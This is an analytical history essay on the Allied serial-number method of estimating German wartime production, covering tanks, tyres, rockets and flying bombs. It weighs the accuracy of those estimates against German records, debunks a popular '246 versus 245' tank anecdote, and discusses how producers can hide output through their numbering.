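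The true share was probably somewhat lower, because some makers must have changed models before they reached the 25th number. If the share of numbers in use fell steadily from the bottom of the block, the Mark II figure would be about 54 per cent. If 300 of the 1,200 chassis numbers belonged to Mark IIs, sampling error could also easily move the 60 per cent by four points either way. Ignoring the gaps would cause a much larger error than either of these.

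The table is also a rough check on the sample. Makers filled blocks from the bottom, so in a fair sample no quarter of a block should clearly exceed the one below it, and none does. The analysts also had an independent check, because tank engines, which only two firms made, had their own serial numbers.

The resulting report gave the yearly output of each type of tank from 1939 to 1942, the number of assemblers and their relative importance. It was less detailed than the tyre report, which had given monthly figures.

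Chassis numbers became harder to use as the war went on. *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)* lists the second model from MAN, one of the four original Panther makers, as starting at 210255. That number was in the middle of a block, so the rule of hundreds no longer held. MAN's third model, begun in March 1944, started at 120301, so a newer Panther could carry a much lower number than an older one from the same factory.

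### Who was behind the codes?

Until letter codes came in during 1940, a tank's nameplate identified its assembler. Michael Heidler, a German writer on weapons markings, described the code system in *Small Arms Review* in 2012. The army had previously given suppliers code numbers, and when these reached 999, in April 1940, it switched to groups of up to three lower-case letters. It assigned most of them at random and kept the lists so secret that assembly plants did not know their own suppliers' codes. In 1944 the gunmaker Mauser sent out a questionnaire to find out who its suppliers were, and some of them did not answer.

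The analysts dealt with random letter codes by ignoring the letters and comparing the objects they were on. Heidler is right that nobody could have solved such codes mathematically. He also says there is no proof that the Allies tried to decode them, but Ruggles and Brodie had described the Allied effort in print 65 years earlier.

Each assembler had its own style of nameplate, with distinctive printing on copper, plastic, steel or zinc, and most kept that style when they replaced their name with a code. The Krupp works in Magdeburg filed its name and trademark off the old plates and stamped "bqo" on them. The collectors' list *German Ordnance Codes* (2026) confirms that bqo was Krupp's Grusonwerk in Magdeburg. Some firms changed their plates but kept using bands of chassis numbers that the analysts had already linked to them. Others kept their army inspectors. Each plant had an inspector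 who tested every tank and stamped it with a personal number, which stayed the same when the codes came in. In a few cases a German clerk had written the firm's real name in a tank's log book.

Inspectors' stamps could also connect different products. Before the Germans began firing V-2 rockets at England, one came down in Sweden, and the Allies flew the wreckage to England. The analysts found over 200 sets of markings on it but hardly any makers' names. The venturi, the opening for the jet, had a very small stamp from inspector 109. They looked up 109 in a file arranged by inspection number and found it on certain heavy shells from a maker with the code "aux". A second file, arranged by maker, listed other ammunition from aux and the other inspection stamps on it. Some of those stamps also appeared next to the symbol P* on older ammunition, from before makers used codes. The maker that used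 P* was Polte, in Magdeburg, which had introduced a special 2 cm anti-aircraft shell and had at one time been the only firm to make such ammunition.

The shell was better evidence than the letter P. Heidler explains that P was Polte's mark, but that during the years of secret rearmament other firms put P and a number on their ammunition to pass it off as Polte's. The Allies verified after the war that Polte had made the venturi, and *German Ordnance Codes* also lists aux as the code for Polte's Magdeburg works.

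The analysts could not identify some gun makers from their codes, and they never identified the firm that assembled the rockets.

### Gearboxes and dated parts

After the first tank report, the analysts examined captured tanks more closely and found a better set of serial numbers on the gearboxes. For each type of tank, these numbers ran in one or two unbroken series, with no bands or half-empty blocks. To estimate tank output, the analysts took the number of gearboxes Germany had made and subtracted those used to replace broken ones.

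The analysts needed hundreds of chassis numbers to find every maker's bands and measure how fully each maker had used them, but one or two fairly new tanks were enough to update an estimate from gearbox numbers. A single serial number is nearly worthless in the statistics of the German tank problem, but here the analyst also knows that the tank is new. Suppose its other parts show that it left the factory in November and its gearbox is number 5,800. The gearbox must then be one of the latest, and the total in November cannot have been far from 5,800. If a tank built in September has gearbox number 5,200, the factory made about 600 gearboxes in between. In this way the analysts knew the Panther's November 1944 output by January 1945.

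Chassis markings gave only the year a tank was assembled, and late in the war some tanks lacked even that. Analysts could estimate the month from the tank's parts, many of which were marked with the month they passed inspection. If Allied troops captured a tank in December 1944 and the dates on its parts ran from June to October, it was probably assembled in November. A replacement part could make the estimate too late, since a gearbox fitted at a repair depot might be newer than the tank.

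The analysts could tell from the same dates how long parts waited before assembly and how long the finished tank took to reach the front.

Guns, radiators, turret motors and wheels also had useful numbers, but the collectors had been gathering markings more or less indiscriminately, often missing valuable ones and spending time on useless ones. The analysts therefore drew up a form for each type of equipment, with spaces for 40 to 50 important groups of markings, and a manual with photographs so that every field team would record them in the same way. In London they filed and charted the markings as they arrived, so they could see at once when a new number contradicted or extended an earlier estimate.

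Captured documents were still important. The April 1944 report on trucks and half-tracks drew on about 4,000 sets of markings, three-quarters of them from documents. It gave yearly output by maker and model for 1940 to 1942, covering nearly 50 makers and more than 70 models.

### The Panther estimate

Just before D-Day, when rumours of large-scale Panther production worried army intelligence, the analysts had two of the tanks, one handed over by the Soviet Union and the other captured by British or American troops. They concluded from the markings that the Soviet gift was completed in March 1943 and the other tank in February 1944. To estimate how many Panthers Germany was making, they used the mould numbers on the rubber tyres of the road wheels (often called bogie wheels). They already understood these numbers from their work on truck tyres.

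The tyres on the March 1943 tank all came from one plant. Ruggles and Brodie say that there were 48, with mould numbers from 1 to 9, and that each number appeared between three and eight times. Because the numbers repeated so often, the plant almost certainly had just nine moulds. If a tenth had been in regular use, the chance of finding none of that mould's tyres among the 48 would have been 0.9⁴⁸, or less than 1 per cent.

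The tyres on the February 1944 tank came from three firms. The highest mould number on about 20 tyres from one firm was 77, which implied that the firm had about 80 moulds. The analysts estimated the other two firms' moulds in the same way. In less than a year, the industry had gone from perhaps nine moulds to at least 77 at one firm alone. Even without a production figure, this increase suggested that Germany was preparing to build a great many Panthers.

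The formula fits moulds better than it fits captured tanks. If a firm runs all its moulds at full capacity, each makes wheels at about the same rate, so a wheel on a tank is about equally likely to have come from any of them.

The analysts then used the number of moulds to estimate tank production in two ways. They asked British wheel makers how many wheels that many moulds could produce, set aside a percentage for replacements, and assumed that the rest went to new tanks. They also counted the moulds used to make wheels for the Mark III, Mark IV and Mark VI (Tiger), compared those counts with the output of those tanks as estimated from serial numbers, and applied the relationship to the Panther. The two methods gave similar results. By February 1944 Germany was making 270 Panthers a month, provided that tank assembly was keeping up with the capacity for making wheels.

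According to Ruggles and Brodie, the actual figure for that month was 276. *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)* shows the army accepting 256 Panthers in February 1944, while the makers' figures on the same page total 266. Depending on the record, the estimate was between 2 per cent too low and 5 per cent too high.

The estimate was closer than anyone could have expected, given that the number of moulds at each firm was uncertain by several per cent, British experience may not have matched German practice, and the allowance for replacements was partly a guess. The analysts were somewhat lucky, but the army did not need such accuracy. It wanted to know whether the Panther would be rare in France, and an estimate of 200 or 350 would have led to the same answer.

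The warning came early enough to be useful. Tank Archives' *Panther's Ins and Outs* (2023) cites a March 1944 intelligence report that no one had seen a Panther outside the Eastern Front. In May, British intelligence reported that the Germans were building large numbers of them. It is not clear whether the wheels prompted the May report.

Ruggles and Brodie describe a Panther with 48 wheels, six on each of eight axles, which looks wrong. Most descriptions of the tank give 32, and The Tank Museum gives 36. Early Tigers did have 48, so Ruggles and Brodie may have confused the two tanks. But their mould numbers are very hard to reconcile with 32 tyres. If one of nine numbers appears eight times and the others at least three times each, the total is at least 32, so with only 32 tyres the others must each appear exactly three times. The chance of such a pattern is about 1 in 100,000, while the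 counts look quite ordinary for 48 tyres. Perhaps someone included spare wheels, or Ruggles and Brodie misremembered the counts too.

The number of wheels per tank doesn't affect the estimate of 80 moulds, but it does affect the conversion from wheels to tanks. Enough wheels for 270 tanks with 48 each would equip 405 tanks with 32 each. The two methods agree, which is some reassurance that the analysts used the right number at the time, although the comparison with other tanks may also have involved wheel counts.

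It is also unclear where the second tank came from. Ruggles and Brodie say Sicily, but the fighting there ended in August 1943, six months before the tank's estimated assembly date. Mainland Italy is much more likely. Tank Archives dates the first Panther in British hands there to July 1944, too late for an estimate made before D-Day, but a contributor to the online forum thread *Panthers tested in 1944* mentions one taken in Italy on 23 May. A tank built in February could well have been lost in May. That left only two weeks to ship it to England before D-Day, but someone could have sent the markings ahead.

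The Panther supplied by the Soviet Union is easier to trace. Tank and AFV News' *From the Vault* describes a British report on its trials in 1944, which ended when the tank caught fire. It appears to be an early production model, which fits an assembly date of March 1943.

### How old was the ammunition?

At one point in the war, prisoners and reports from the ground suggested that the Germans were running short of ammunition. If so, the ammunition factories might be a good target for bombers. The analysts could test this without estimating production, because every piece of German ammunition was marked with the exact day it was assembled. Captured stocks would be new if the army was firing shells almost as soon as the factories delivered them, but much of the ammunition would be old if there were large reserves.

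The lag can also give a rough estimate of the reserves. If a factory makes 10,000 shells a day and the army typically uses them 200 days later, about two million shells are between the factory and the guns. A captured dump is an imperfect guide because it contains shells the Germans had not yet fired and may include old stock that nobody wanted. The analysts had dates from several theatres of war, which reduces this problem.

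The analysts found that the pipeline was more than adequate for all but a few types of ammunition. Some areas did have shortages, but the Allies later learned that transport difficulties had caused them. Bombing the factories would have taken a long time to affect the troops, and the Allies rejected the ammunition industry as a target largely because of this analysis.

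## How accurate were the estimates, and why were they better than other intelligence?

Ruggles and Brodie set the serial-number estimates beside the records of the German armaments ministry, often called the Speer Ministry after Albert Speer, its head from February 1942. For tanks they added figures from Munitions Record No. 24, dated 10 August 1942, which gave the combined view of American and British intelligence agencies at that time:

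| Tanks made in | Serial numbers | Munitions Record No. 24 | Speer Ministry | Error of serial-number estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | −4% |

The Munitions Record came from conventional intelligence, meaning agents, prisoners, prewar capacity and the assumed equipment of German units. Its figures were about eight times too high for June 1940 and between four and six times too high for June 1941 and August 1942. The ratio shrank only because German output grew. The agencies gave the same figure for both later months, while actual output rose by a quarter between them. The serial-number estimates roughly doubled between June 1940 and August 1942, while production nearly tripled.

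The 39 per cent error for June 1940 may come partly from comparing a yearly average with a single month. The analysts' first tank report gave only yearly totals, so they almost certainly did not count June's tanks separately. Output also varied sharply from month to month. According to *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* (2016), an online compilation based largely on books by the tank historian Thomas Jentz, the German army accepted 127 Mark III tanks in July 1941 and 179 in August.

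The yearly figures are probably a better test. For 1942, the prevailing Allied estimate was about 18,000 tanks and the serial-number estimate was 3,400. The compilation lists 3,951 tanks accepted that year, excluding the Czech-designed 38(t), so the analysts were at least 14 per cent too low. The prevailing estimate of all the tanks Germany had ever made was about 40,000, while the analysts put the total at no more than 14,000. Adding the compilation's figures for the Mark III, Mark IV and Tiger to those for the other types in Military Wiki's *German armored fighting vehicle production during World War II* gives roughly 13,000 by the end of 1942.

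### Tyres, trucks, half-tracks and guns

Ruggles and Brodie published similar comparisons for other equipment. They had an earlier Allied estimate for only some of it:

| Product | Serial numbers | Speer Ministry | Error | Earlier Allied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and car tyres, monthly, 1943 | 147,000 | 159,700 | −8% | |
| Aircraft tyres, monthly, 1943 | 28,500 | 26,400 | +8% | |
| **All tyres, monthly, 1943** | **175,500** | **186,100** | **−6%** | **900,000–1,200,000** |
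| Light trucks, 1942 | 16,500 | 14,436 | +14% | |
| Medium trucks, 1942 | 62,300 | 53,429 | +17% | |
| Heavy trucks, 1942 | 18,500 | 11,962 | +55% | |
| **All trucks, 1942** | **97,300** | **79,827** | **+22%** | **about 200,000** |
| Half-tracks, 1941 | 7,850 | 8,436 | −7% | |
| Half-tracks, 1942 | 9,550 | 10,150 | −6% | |
| Half-tracks, 1943 | 17,000 | 16,971 | 0% | |
| Half-tracks, 1944 | 14,500 | 17,134 | −15% | |
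| **All half-tracks, 1941–44** | **48,900** | **52,691** | **−7%** | |
| 7.5 cm anti-tank guns (Pak 40), 1942 | 2,200 | 2,112 | +4% | |
| 7.5 cm tank guns (KwK 40), 1944 | 3,300 | 3,360 | −2% | |
| 7.5 cm Panther guns (KwK 42), 1944 | 3,350 | 4,210 | −20% | |

The tyre estimates are for January to March 1943, while the German figures are averages for the whole year. Ruggles and Brodie say output was steady throughout 1943, so the difference in period probably matters little. They also say their estimates for individual tyre plants tended to be slightly high, because some makers' serial numbers included motorcycle tyres. That is hard to reconcile with a total that was 6 per cent too low, unless they underestimated some of the other plants by more.

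The estimate for trucks is the weakest in the table. When Ruggles and Brodie checked their estimates for individual plants against the plants' own records, the estimates were almost never too high, so they suspected that the ministry had counted only trucks made directly for the military. They may be right, but if the ministry's total is too low, the earlier Allied estimate of 200,000 was also less wrong than it looks.

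The two largest underestimates in the table, for half-tracks and Panther guns, are both for 1944. The half-track report came out in March 1945, when vehicles built late in 1944 had had little time to reach the front and be captured. This delay could explain much of the 15 per cent underestimate, though Ruggles and Brodie do not discuss it.

The analysts estimated V-2 rocket production fairly accurately once the Germans were firing the rockets. For four successive periods between mid-September 1944 and mid-February 1945, they estimated 1,030, 700, 1,100 and 700 rockets, while actual production was 900, 600, 1,100 and 700. Each study appeared only about two weeks after the period it covered.

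The estimates also showed how production was divided among firms. For the Panther in 1944, they put MAN's share at 40 per cent, Daimler-Benz's at 29 and that of the Hanover firm MNH at 28. The German records gave 35, 31 and 31 per cent, and the production counts in *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* give 36, 31 and 32. The largest error, five percentage points, would not have misled anyone choosing which plant to bomb.

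Ruggles and Brodie conclude that more than 90 per cent of their estimates were accurate enough to be useful, and that all the large errors were underestimates. The estimates for assault guns and the first report on rockets were far too low. Ruggles and Brodie do not define "large", but the estimate for heavy trucks was 55 per cent too high, which looks like an exception. The chart behind their summary also leaves out flying bombs, which the analysts badly overestimated.

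### "246 a month, against 245"

Popular accounts describe a much more impressive result. In this version, statisticians used captured serial numbers to estimate that Germany made 246 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942. Spies had estimated about 1,400, and German records later showed that the actual number was 245.

The story seems to go back to a column by the economist Gavyn Davies in *The Guardian* of 20 July 2006. A forum member, syscom3, reposted the column in *How a statistical formula won the war*. Davies introduced the story as one that "is said to be true". The blog Bytes of Science (2006) had repeated all three figures by August.

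The monthly tank production rates given for a 28-month period are almost certainly averages of the three rows in Ruggles and Brodie's tank table, which cover only three separate months. The serial-number estimates of 169, 244 and 327 average 246.7, the German figures of 122, 271 and 342 average exactly 245, and the figures in Munitions Record No. 24 average 1,367, or about 1,400.

The average estimate of 246 tanks a month is so close to the actual average of 245 because the errors cancel. The analysts were 47 tanks too high for June 1940, then 27 and 15 too low for the two later months. They were wrong by about 30 tanks a month on average, or 12 per cent, so the close match makes the method look far more accurate than it was. An error of 12 per cent was still excellent when other intelligence was wrong by a factor of five.

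The column is also misleading about how the analysts worked. Isegoria's *How a statistical formula won the war* (2006) quotes Davies as writing that the serial numbers came from captured Mark V tanks. The German army accepted its first Mark Vs, or Panthers, in January 1943, after the period in question. The column uses the formula for the German tank problem. Applied to the partly used blocks of Mark II chassis numbers, that formula would have given a total about two-thirds too high, even for an analyst who already knew which bands were in use.

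A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security (2006) noticed the problem with the dates within weeks, but the story still spread and changed as it did. Mental Floss' *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them* gives the statisticians' estimate as 255 tanks a month and the true figure as 256.

### Is the comparison fair?

The conventional estimators were at a disadvantage in Ruggles and Brodie's table because they had to estimate in August 1942 what Germany was making that same month. The serial-number analysts began work in 1943 and looked back at 1940 to 1942 with the help of documents captured in the meantime, so we would expect their estimates to be better.

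But hindsight probably explains only a small part of the difference. According to Ruggles and Brodie, the accepted total was still about 40,000 tanks when the first serial-number report on tanks appeared, so the other agencies had not corrected the error by then. The serial-number analysts could also estimate recent production, as they did for rockets and the Panthers built in November 1944.

A more serious worry is that Ruggles and Brodie, who wrote the assessment, had practised the method themselves and chose which rival figures to print. They quote one document for tanks and give no date or source for the rival figures on tyres and trucks. They report no conventional intelligence estimates for any kind of equipment in 1944, by which time the analysts had more practice. In early 1942, according to the CIA review of the study of German supplies in Russia, the Washington analysts had no earlier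 work of the kind to learn from.

The columns might also count different things. German factories put guns on tank chassis in many ways, and a source may or may not count the resulting vehicles as tanks. The most common was the turretless assault gun. The Speer Ministry's figure of 342 tanks for August 1942 must exclude assault guns. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists 323 tanks for that month (231 Mark IIIs, 84 Mark IVs and 8 Tigers) and 80 assault guns, so a total that included both would be at least 403.

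If the Munitions Record included such vehicles, the comparison with 342 is somewhat unfair. But even on the broadest definition, the estimate of 1,550 for August 1942 was more than three times too high. Military Wiki counts everything the Germans built on a tank chassis, including assault guns, self-propelled artillery and tank destroyers. Its totals are 1,888 vehicles in 1940, 3,623 in 1941 and 5,530 in 1942, or about 157, 302 and 461 a month.

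Historians who did not take part in the work give a more mixed picture of wartime intelligence, though they do not defend these particular numbers. Guglielmo concludes that economists played a crucial role in military intelligence. His sources include a 1992 interview with Ruggles and Alexander's 1945 letter, so his account of serial numbers presumably relies in part on the same people. Bell's 2014 doctoral thesis argues that prisoners, agents and other human sources were important to the British war effort and that historians have neglected them in favour of codebreaking. Ruggles and Brodie's low opinion of such sources may therefore be too sweeping, although a prisoner could know a lot about a weapon or a unit without knowing how many tanks Germany made.

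The British had their own experts on German armour. According to Chris Intel Corner (2013), the official history of British intelligence has an appendix on those experts' assessments of German tanks and anti-tank guns. The appendix is the natural place to check whether the British had privately reached lower figures than those in the Munitions Record.

### Why the serial numbers did better

A paper by the British Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, catalogued by History Commons, shows how an expectation could get into a conventional estimate. The armed services would first suggest how large Germany's forces were likely to become. The Ministry of Economic Warfare would then work out whether German industry could maintain forces of that size after meeting minimum civilian needs. This was a reasonable way to test whether a forecast was possible, but it started from the services' opinion of the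 German army and did not measure what the factories were making.

Ruggles and Brodie thought this opinion was badly inflated. They blamed a myth of German invincibility, which Nazi propagandists had built on the quick victories in Poland and France. An analyst who believed the myth would have found 1,550 tanks a month plausible, since a country that had beaten France in six weeks presumably had a great many tanks.

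Serial numbers came from the manufacturers' own records and could contradict such a belief. Suppose Germany had really built 40,000 tanks and numbered them in a single series. If the Allies captured 20 at random, the chance that all 20 came from the first 14,000 would be 0.35²⁰, or less than one in a billion. The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers. The figure of 40,000 could be right only if nearly two-thirds of all German tanks had stayed out of Allied hands and out of the captured papers. Unused serial numbers could not explain the gap either, because they make the estimate too high.

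The analysts still had to use their judgement, for instance about unused chassis numbers and spare gearboxes, but these choices could have only a limited effect on the estimate. If one gearbox in five was a spare and the analyst assumed one in ten, the estimate of tank production would be about 12 per cent too high. Estimates from prewar capacity left far more to the analyst's judgement.

The separate serial numbers on chassis, engines and gearboxes also helped, because a mistake about one series did not usually carry over to the others. The agencies behind the Munitions Record also agreed with one another, but their agreement was much weaker evidence if they had all started from the same beliefs about Germany. Cross-checking works only if analysts act on the results. The analysts knew that their assault-gun figures contradicted the serial numbers on the guns, but they kept those figures,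 which were wrong.

Finally, more data made the estimates better. The most complete rocket study used only 25 sets of markings, but V-2s were numbered in a simple continuous series, and 25 random numbers from such a series give an estimate of the total with an error of about 4 per cent. More reports from prisoners do not have the same effect. When many prisoners have heard the same rumour, averaging their reports does not correct its errors.

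The OSS used a similar approach to estimate casualties. Guglielmo's sources include one OSS study that estimated German losses from officers' published obituaries, and another on the ratio of officers killed to other ranks killed. The Germans had produced the obituaries, like the serial numbers, for their own purposes. An analyst still needed the ratio to estimate total deaths from officer deaths, but that one assumption was easier to check than a whole model of the German army.

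### What the estimates changed

The tyre figures should have changed how bombing planners saw the industry. If Germany had been making a million tyres a month, it would probably have had plenty to spare, and bombers would have had to destroy most of the industry before the army ran short. At 186,000 a month, Germany had far fewer to spare, and five firms made most of them. The lower figure also meant that Germany needed far less rubber than the Allies had supposed.

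Ruggles and Brodie say that the tyre study gave planners a firm basis for judging the industry as a target, but they don't say what the planners decided. The one raid they mention took place before the first report was finished, so the report cannot have prompted it.

Ruggles and Brodie are more definite about the targets the Allies rejected. The ages of captured shells helped to rule out the ammunition industry as a target. Markings on flying bombs showed that some 50 firms were making the components, so there was no single plant worth attacking, and the makers of rocket parts were similarly scattered. The analysts did not update their comprehensive truck study, partly because they thought the truck industry had little strategic importance. If Ruggles and Brodie are right, much of the work's practical value came from raids the Allies did not fly. The only direct evidence for this is their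 own account, and the number of bombers saved is unknown.

The warning about the Panther was correct. The Germans had built about 3,200 of them by the end of May 1944. In February 1944 the army accepted slightly more Panthers than Mark IVs, which had been its main medium tank until then. Allied troops landing in France could expect to meet Panthers regularly.

It is less clear that anyone acted on the warning. Ruggles and Brodie write that the Western Allies were forewarned, but they name no plan, order or shipment that changed as a result. A few months was also too short to design and build a better tank. The Allies had known about the Tiger for much longer, and it still outclassed every British and American tank in the second half of the war, according to East (2020), a thesis on how the two countries responded to it. At best, the warning could have affected how commanders prepared the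 troops and which guns and ammunition the troops took to France.

The Guardian column goes further, claiming that the low tank estimates emboldened the Allies to attack in the west in 1944. The Allies had many other reasons to think that Germany was weakening. In September 1944 the N.Z. Press Association's *Depleted Reich* said that the Allies had acted on D-Day on a newly released secret report about Germany's internal condition. The report, prepared by a large team of economists under the Ministry of Economic Warfare, dealt with broad questions such as whether Germany was getting supplies through the blockade. The tank analysts' latest news before the landings was that there would be more Panthers than expected, which is very unlikely to have emboldened the Allies.

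## When do serial numbers mislead, and how can a producer hide its output?

The London analysts made their worst errors on flying bombs, rockets and assault guns, though nobody in Germany had set out to cause these errors. The analysts mostly read the numbers correctly, but some of their assumptions about how the Germans built and numbered weapons, or about what the collectors had sent in, were false.

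### Flying bombs

Analysts began work on the V-1 flying bomb as soon as the Germans launched it against London. According to Ruggles and Brodie, the analysts drew up a form for recording more than 100 markings from the wreckage. The numbering of the finished bombs was too complicated to work out from the available sample, so they used the serial numbers of components such as air grids and fuel controls. This meant assuming that the Germans assembled bombs about as fast as they made the parts.

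At first the assumption held. The analysts estimated that the Germans had made 13,000 bombs by the time of the first launch against England, and documents and interviews later put the figure at about 12,000. For June and July 1944 the analysts estimated another 18,000, but the Germans probably finished no more than 6,000. They had run short of sheet metal for final assembly, while the makers of the other parts kept producing them.

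The component series agreed with one another, but they all overstated output because the shortage left fewer finished bombs than components. A factory cannot finish more bombs than its scarcest part allows, so an analyst with a count of every part could use the lowest count. Here, however, the scarce item was a raw material with no serial numbers.

The analysts had a warning, because the Germans were launching far fewer bombs than the estimates implied. But a low launch rate could also have meant that the Germans were saving bombs for a larger attack, and the analysts found no satisfactory explanation during the war. Ruggles and Brodie think the error would have become apparent once the parts makers cut back, but production ended about three months after the shortage began, too soon for that to happen.

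The shortage may not explain the whole error. The Germans had planned for a peak of 6,000 bombs a month, but the estimate for June and July works out to 9,000 a month. If Ruggles and Brodie are right that the serial numbers gave the output of parts correctly, parts makers were running well ahead of the plan. But the estimate for parts may also have been too high. German records cannot settle the question, because the Speer Ministry's V-1 figures contradict the assembly plants' reports.

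### Rockets

The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that the Germans had made at least 670 by 15 September 1944, but they had actually made 1,900. The analysts had markings from only seven rockets, but the small sample was not the main cause of the error. If the Germans had numbered all 1,900 in one series, the chance that seven picked at random would all be numbered 670 or lower would be (670/1,900)⁷, or about 1 in 1,500.

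The analysts missed the experimental rockets, which the Germans numbered in a separate series and used up in tests. None of these fell on England or Belgium, so none were in the sample from there. The analysts knew that test rockets existed because they had examined the one that came down in Sweden, but they could infer very little from a single rocket about how many others there were.

How much this error mattered depends on what the estimate was for. Rockets the Germans had already used up in tests were no threat to London, but they were evidence of how many the factory could build. In the later periods, when the analysts were following the right series, their largest error was 17 per cent.

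### Assault guns and aircraft tyres

The estimates for assault guns were 18 per cent too low for 1940 and 1941, 71 per cent too low for 1942 and 62 per cent too low for 1943. Ruggles and Brodie mainly blame the collectors, who neglected assault guns and concentrated on tanks, including one who had a reputation for favouring Panther tanks.

The estimate for assault guns was too low because the analysts had no markings at all for many types, and a type with no markings adds nothing to the total. If there are ten equally common types and the analysts have markings from only three, the total will be 70 per cent too low even if they estimate those three perfectly. A small sample does not in itself make an estimate too low.

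The analysts could have corrected this error, because their estimates from the serial numbers on the guns themselves were about right. Ruggles and Brodie do not say why the analysts kept the lower figures despite knowing they were doubtful.

For both the assault guns and the flying bombs, a component series pointed to much higher output than other evidence did. The component series was right about the assault guns but wrong about the flying bombs, so it is better to look for the cause of the conflict than to follow a fixed rule of trusting or distrusting the parts. For the assault guns, the analysts could have found the cause in their own files, which had no information on many types. For the flying bombs, the dates on parts might have helped. If unused parts are piling up, newly fired bombs should contain older and older parts, unless the assemblers always take the newest first.

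The tyre sample was also badly biased, with aircraft tyres making up almost 60 per cent of it but only 15 per cent of output. This did little harm to the estimates based on serial numbers, since finding more aircraft tyres does not make the numbers on them any higher. But the analysts had to estimate the output of some small firms from their share of the sample. Suppose one of these firms made 5 per cent of all German tyres but no aircraft tyres. It would have made about 6 per cent of vehicle tyres, but these were only about 40 per cent of the sample, so the firm's share of the sample would have been about 2.4 per cent and its estimated output less than half the true figure. The analysts avoided this error by calculating the shares for aircraft tyres and vehicle tyres separately.

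The correction worked because the analysts knew which tyres the collectors had found too often and had plenty of both kinds. They found no sign that the sample also favoured firms that specialised in certain tyres or supplied certain fronts, apart from the three firms that made aircraft tyres. They could not make a similar correction for assault guns of which they had no examples.

### Ways to hide output

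A producer could cause some of these errors on purpose. Separate series make output look smaller to an enemy who has found only one of them, as with the test rockets, while unused numbers make it look larger.

In a message of 3 February 1944, the Luftwaffe's operations staff warned that enemy intelligence had obtained data "of real value" from the markings that identified units. The warning was not about serial numbers. The British decrypted the message, which Ghost Bombers reproduces.

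A producer could leave the numbers off, but its own mechanics need them. Air War Publications' *German Aircraft Production* gives an example. When the tailplanes of early Messerschmitt Bf 109 F fighters began to break off, the German air ministry issued a compulsory repair order listing, by individual number, the aircraft that mechanics had to strengthen. It could do this because it kept a detailed record of every aircraft built.

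The main ways of hiding output therefore keep some kind of number:

| Method | What it hides | What an enemy can still learn | Cost to the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for makers' names | Which firm made an item | Total output | Repairers need the list of codes |
| Starting the series at a high number | Very little | Total output, from the spread of the numbers | Almost none |
| Leaving ranges unused | The total, which looks too large | The order of manufacture | A list of the ranges in use |
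| Several separate series | The total, which looks too small | The size of each series it has found | More complicated records |
| Encrypted numbers | The total and the order | Everything, if it breaks the cipher or obtains the key | Every depot needs the key |
| Random numbers from a large range | The total and the order | Very little from these numbers alone | A lookup table for every item |

Producers often use separate series even when they aren't trying to hide anything. Crypto Cellar's *Enigma Production at Konski & Krüger* lists the output of a Berlin maker of the Enigma cipher machine. In April 1944 the firm made 200 machines with numbers beginning with A and 120 of the naval M4 model with numbers beginning with M. An enemy who knew only the A series would have missed more than a third of that month's output. The letters prevent two machines from having the same number, but an enemy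 who sees them may also infer that other series exist.

The highest A number that month was 18199, but the firm's running total for the series was 17,693. The M numbers were also about 500 ahead of their total. If both series simply began about 500 too high, this hid almost nothing, because an analyst can estimate output from only the lowest and highest numbers seen, using the formula of Clark and colleagues.

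The Germans may have used a more confusing system for the Luger pistol. Isegoria's *Serial numbers on Lugers were deliberately confusing* (2019) quotes Roy Dunlap's book *Ordnance Went Up Front*, which describes a "code-series system" meant to stop people from adding up the numbers to estimate production. Dunlap never completely solved it. The evidence that the confusion was deliberate is thin, though, and a commenter on the blog thinks it was the codes for makers' names that puzzled Dunlap.

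### Gaps in British aircraft numbers

The evidence of deliberate gaps is better for the serial numbers of British military aircraft. From 1937 the Air Ministry left some ranges unused, which became known as "blackout blocks". One well-documented example is the 260 Halifax III bombers that English Electric built with numbers between LW346 and LW724, a range of 379. Hammond's (2021) forum thread, *Contract number and serial numbers for Halifax MkIII bomber LW682*, lists ten runs of numbers in this range, separated by nine gaps of 12 to 16, and says that the Royal Air Force left such gaps deliberately.

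Lancaster Archive gives the ranges for two batches of Lancaster bombers from Vickers-Armstrong, which have similar gaps. The 1937 order for the Avro Manchester bomber was the first to have them:

| Batch | Aircraft ordered | Range of numbers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, from L7276 | 200 | 309 | 55% |
| Halifax III, from LW346 | 260 | 379 | 46% |
| Lancaster, from HK535 | 200 | 272 | 36% |
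| Lancaster, from PP663 | 200 | 256 | 28% |

The gaps were hard to spot. If the Germans had recovered 20 of these Halifaxes, neighbouring numbers in their sample would have been about 19 apart on average, which is more than any of the deliberate gaps. They would have noticed nothing odd and overestimated output by nearly half. The London analysts could detect unused German tank numbers from the last two digits, because those numbers always came at the end of a block of 100. That method would not have worked on the Halifaxes, because their runs began at irregular points, such as 361, 412 and 459.

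The gaps in the British serial numbers would have hidden much less if the Germans had found out about them, for example from a captured document. Each range of numbers was between 28 and 55 per cent larger than the number of aircraft ordered, so dividing the range by 1.4 gives a figure within about 10 per cent of the order. If the Germans had also known where each run began, they could have estimated the runs one at a time, as O'Neill describes for the German blocks of 100. With 40 recovered Halifaxes, or about four per run, the typical error in the total would have been 6 or 7 per cent. The Germans would still have had to work out which numbers belonged to which type, because the British numbered all their military aircraft in one sequence.

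Unused numbers can only make a force look larger than it is, so they would not help a country that wanted its enemy to underestimate it. They may have suited Britain in 1937, when it was trying to deter Germany.

Some gaps have more ordinary causes, such as cancelled orders. The British cancelled the last 101 of the 200 Lancasters in the PP batch after allotting their serial numbers. An analyst who later saw higher numbers in the same sequence could easily have counted the cancelled aircraft as built.

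### Encrypted and random numbers

A producer can also number its products in order and disguise the numbers. The simplest way is to replace each digit with a letter, using a key such as BLACKHORSE, in which B means 1, L means 2 and so on to E, which means 0. Tank 137 then becomes BAO. A mechanic can decode this in seconds, but the enemy can probably break it with a few dozen dated tanks. Tanks 100 to 199 all begin with B and tanks 200 to 299 with L. Sorting the tanks by date therefore gives the order of the letters, much as sorting tyres by serial number gave the order of the months.

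A modern cipher can turn each serial number into a different six-digit number with no visible order. Anyone with the key can reverse this, so the producer does not need a lookup table. But every depot that has to date a tank needs the key, and if one copy leaks, the enemy can sort every tank it has recorded into production order.

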